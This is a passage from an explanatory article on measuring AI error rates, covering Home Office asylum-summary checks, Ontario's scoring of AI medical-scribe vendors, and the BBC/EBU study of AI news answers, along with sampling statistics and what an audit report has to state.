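With *p* = 45/203 and *n* = 203, this gives 22.2% ± 5.7 points, or 16.5% to 27.9%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate, gives 17.0% to 28.4%.

Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of the summaries. Illingworth calculates the same share from a total of about 70,000 cases, which is the Home Office's monthly average of 17,515 multiplied by four. The number of summaries isn't public.

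Checking only a small share of the summaries hardly affects the estimate of the overall failure rate. The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number checked, so 203 random summaries out of 7,000 would give nearly the same interval as 203 out of 70,000. Narrowing the margin of error to 2 percentage points would take about 1,620 checks for a total of 70,000 summaries and about 1,340 for 7,000.

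The share matters to claimants because specialists can't catch errors in summaries they don't read. If the tool wrote 70,000 summaries and the sample was random, about 12,000 to 20,000 would have failed the first review.

It also isn't clear how the specialists chose the 203. Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", which can mean either a random draw or a handful of conveniently chosen files. Suppose 10% of transcripts are very long, and 60% of their summaries fail, compared with 15% of the rest. The true failure rate is 19.5%, but specialists who picked equal numbers of long and short transcripts would find about 37.5%. Checking more files in the same way would narrow the confidence interval, but the estimate would still be too high.

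### Whether caseworkers make up for the failures

The government's main reply is that a faulty summary doesn't decide a claim. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers have to read all the evidence. In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson repeated that the tools "do not make decisions on claims" (quoted by Bot Mutiny from WIRED) and said the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations.

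Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved in the pilot were minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead. This goes too far, because someone who knows roughly what a transcript contains can read every page of it faster, and officials in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory and helped orient them. But the pilot didn't record how closely anyone read, so officials may also have saved time by skimming.

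The Home Office could test its reply with the 45 failed summaries. For each one, an auditor would compare the official's written decision with the transcript to see whether the error had carried over. Counting complaints can't replace this test. Illingworth reports that the inbox for bad summaries received seven reports from caseworkers in four months, and he rightly treats this as evidence about the inbox rather than about the summaries. The Home Office's monthly quality check can't replace the test either, because it covers whether caseworkers read all the evidence but doesn't cover the summaries.

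An outside inspection might settle more. According to Bot Mutiny, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for further information while choosing next year's topics, but hasn't confirmed that they will include the tools.

### Two recordings and twenty vendors

In Ontario, a provincial purchasing agency called Supply Ontario approved 20 vendors of *AI scribes*, programs that listen to a medical consultation and write the notes. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the doctor and patient had said. Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the approved vendors:

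| Error in the notes | Vendors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Named a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed them in both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented content could directly affect treatment. One example was the statement "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. Some notes also added referrals or blood tests that the doctor hadn't mentioned.

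These counts are of vendors rather than notes, so although 12 of 20 vendors named the wrong drug, it doesn't follow that 60% of an average doctor's notes will. If one drug name was hard to hear in one recording, that could have caused all 12 errors. The recordings may also have been harder or easier than most consultations.

Two recordings also give very little information about any one product. Suppose a vendor's notes named the right drug both times. If its system gets the drug wrong in a share *p* of consultations, the chance of two correct notes is (1 − *p*)². That chance is still 5% when *p* is about 78%, so even a system that usually gets the drug wrong could have produced two correct notes.

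The two notes may not have been typical of the product either, because the vendors generated them away from the evaluators and sent them in. The vendors had to attest that the notes were unedited, but the auditor general warns that they could have processed the recordings several times and submitted the best results. If a system makes a serious error in half its notes and the vendor submits the best of five, the submitted note has only a 3% chance of containing one. The auditor general does not accuse any vendor of doing this. Supply Ontario agreed with the recommendation to require live demonstrations in future, but said only that it would "consider" using them.

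### Passing with no points for accuracy

Vendors first had to declare that they met certain requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 and approved those with at least 371 points. The table shows some of the criteria:

| Criterion | Maximum | Average for approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
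| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| All criteria, including others | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had its own minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still get 510 points, 139 above the pass mark. If it also scored zero for security and bias controls, it could get 437. An approved vendor with average scores would still have passed, with 393 points, if it had lost all 12 of its points for accuracy.

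Domestic presence had far more influence. A vendor with no points for it could score at most 530 − 159 = 371, exactly the pass mark, so it needed full marks for everything else. A vendor whose scribe wrote worthless notes could therefore pass more easily than one with an excellent scribe but no presence in Ontario.

Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases of AI systems. It rejected the auditor general's recommendation to give accuracy more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave accuracy enough weight. A requirement that every vendor must meet can be stricter than any number of points, but in the first stage vendors attested to their own compliance. The test notes, in which evaluators found errors, counted only towards the 20 points.

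Doctors were supposed to catch the remaining errors. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors with technology, told them in its guidelines to review the notes. The software didn't have to make them confirm that they had, and Supply Ontario has said it will look into whether future contracts can require this. As with the asylum summaries, the system's safety depends on a human check that nobody has measured.

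### News answers and the "significant issue"

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used a much stricter rule in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in May and June 2025. The developers have since replaced the versions tested.

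The journalists graded each answer on several criteria, including accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. An answer failed if it had a "significant issue" on any criterion, and 45% of the answers did. If the EBU had also counted minor issues, 81% would have failed.

An answer could count toward the 45% with significant issues just because it gave no source for a correct statement, so the 45% isn't a rate of misreading. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. These shares add up to 51%, so at least 6% of answers had both problems.

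The 45% is a combined rate for four assistants. Gemini's answers had significant issues 76% of the time, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

The sample also contains less information than its size suggests. The main results come from about 2,700 answers, but these were answers to a common set of 30 questions. Answers to the same question tend to go wrong together, for instance when a story has changed since the model's training. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers by the *design effect*:

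design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per question, about 90, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two answers to the same question. If *ρ* were only 0.05, the design effect would be 5.45, and the 2,700 answers would give about as much information as 500 independent ones. The margin of error on the 45% would rise from 1.9 points to 4.4, and it would still apply only to questions like the 30 that people chose for the study.

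### Designing a pass mark

The three rules can give different results for the same work. Take an output that is accurate in every sentence but leaves out the fact that matters most:

| Audit | What counts as a failure | Result for this output |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below | Passes unless a specialist finds it not useful |
| Supply Ontario | Fewer than 371 of 530 points in total | Costs the vendor some of its 20 points for accuracy |
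| EBU and BBC | A significant issue on any criterion | Fails if the journalist considers the missing context significant |

Adding up points makes sense when strength in one area compensates for weakness in another. A scribe's lower price can make up for a clumsy screen layout, but not for recording the wrong drug. The auditor needs a separate minimum for errors that no other quality can offset, and should identify those errors using the standard of materiality chosen before the audit.

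Failing an output for any serious fault avoids that problem, but the failure rate rises with the number of criteria. If an output has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent criteria, its chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. An auditor who uses this rule should publish the rate for each criterion as well as the total, as the EBU and BBC did for sourcing and accuracy.

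A pass mark for a whole system also has to allow for chance. Suppose Ontario tested each scribe on 30 recordings and rejected any that named a wrong drug. A good system that makes this error in 1% of consultations would still fail 26% of the time. With 100 recordings and up to three errors allowed, the results would be much better:

| True rate of wrong drugs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
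| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | Under 1% |

This test reliably distinguishes a 1% error rate from a 10% error rate, but about a quarter of systems with a 5% error rate would pass. If Ontario considered 5% unacceptable, it would need to test more recordings or permit fewer errors. The buyer should decide which error rate is unacceptable before choosing the number of tests and the number of errors permitted.

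### When the sample contains no failures

An auditor who checks 300 random summaries and finds no failures can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 1%. With 70,000 summaries, a rate of 1% would mean 700 failures.

If a large sample of *n* checks has no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean checks. This also assumes that the checker finds every failure. If specialists notice only half of them, 300 clean checks are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%.

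### Checking high-stakes cases more often

A random sample can give a good overall rate but reveal almost nothing about the cases where errors do the most damage. Suppose 5% of asylum interviews contain an account of torture. A random sample of 200 summaries would include only about ten from such interviews. Even if all ten passed, the failure rate for these cases could be as high as 26%.

The auditor can instead divide the summaries into torture cases and all others, and check 100 chosen at random from each group. If 30 of the torture cases fail, compared with 20 of the others, the failure rate for torture cases is 30%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. With only 10 torture cases, the margin would have been about 28 points.

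The auditor can't just add the two groups together. That would give 50 failures in 200, or 25%, because torture cases make up half the sample but only 5% of the work. Each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 20% = 20.5%

The extra precision on torture cases has a cost. The margin on the overall rate is now 7.5 points, compared with 5.6 for a random sample of 200. How to divide the checks depends on what the auditor wants to know. To estimate the total harm as precisely as possible, the number of checks in each group should be proportional to

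*N* × *h* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *N* is the number of summaries in the group, *h* the harm from one failure and *p* the expected failure rate. If a failure in a torture case does 50 times as much harm as one in another case, about 150 of the 200 checks should go to torture cases.

The ratio of 50 to 1 is a judgement, but even a rough ratio is enough to show that ten checks would be too few. It matters more that the auditor assigns cases to groups using the transcripts. If the auditor used the summaries, a case whose summary leaves out the torture would go in the low-stakes group, where the auditor is less likely to check it.

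### What an audit report has to state

To interpret a failure rate, a reader needs the following information:

- **The unit and the total.** The report should specify whether it counts claims, summaries, consultations or vendors, and how many the system produced in the period.
- **The system.** This includes the model, its version, the prompt and the dates, since an update can make an old rate irrelevant.
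- **The selection.** The report should explain who chose the sample and how, whether anyone removed faulty outputs first, and whether several outputs came from the same source or question.
- **The failure rule.** Readers need every criterion, the score that counts as a failure on each, and the date when the auditor set the rule.
- **Every result.** Passes, failures and undecided cases should add up to the number checked.
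- **The checkers' reliability.** A second reviewer should examine some of the passes as well as the failures, without knowing the first verdict.
- **The uncertainty.** The report should give a confidence interval, separate rates for high-stakes groups, and the weights used to combine them.
- **What happened next.** Readers need to know whether people acted on the faulty outputs, and how many of the errors reached a decision.

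For the asylum tool, a report with invented figures might read: "Between August and November, GPT-4o wrote 60,000 summaries with the same prompt. A computer drew 400 at random, before any screening. Under a rule set in July, specialists failed a summary if it contradicted the transcript or left out a fact central to the claim. They failed 72, passed 320 and could not agree on 8. The failure rate is 18% (95% interval 15% to 22%), or 20% if all 8 disputed summaries count as failures. Second reviewers read 100 of the passed summaries without knowing the first verdict and failed 4. For 9 of the 72 failed summaries, the error appeared in the official's written decision."
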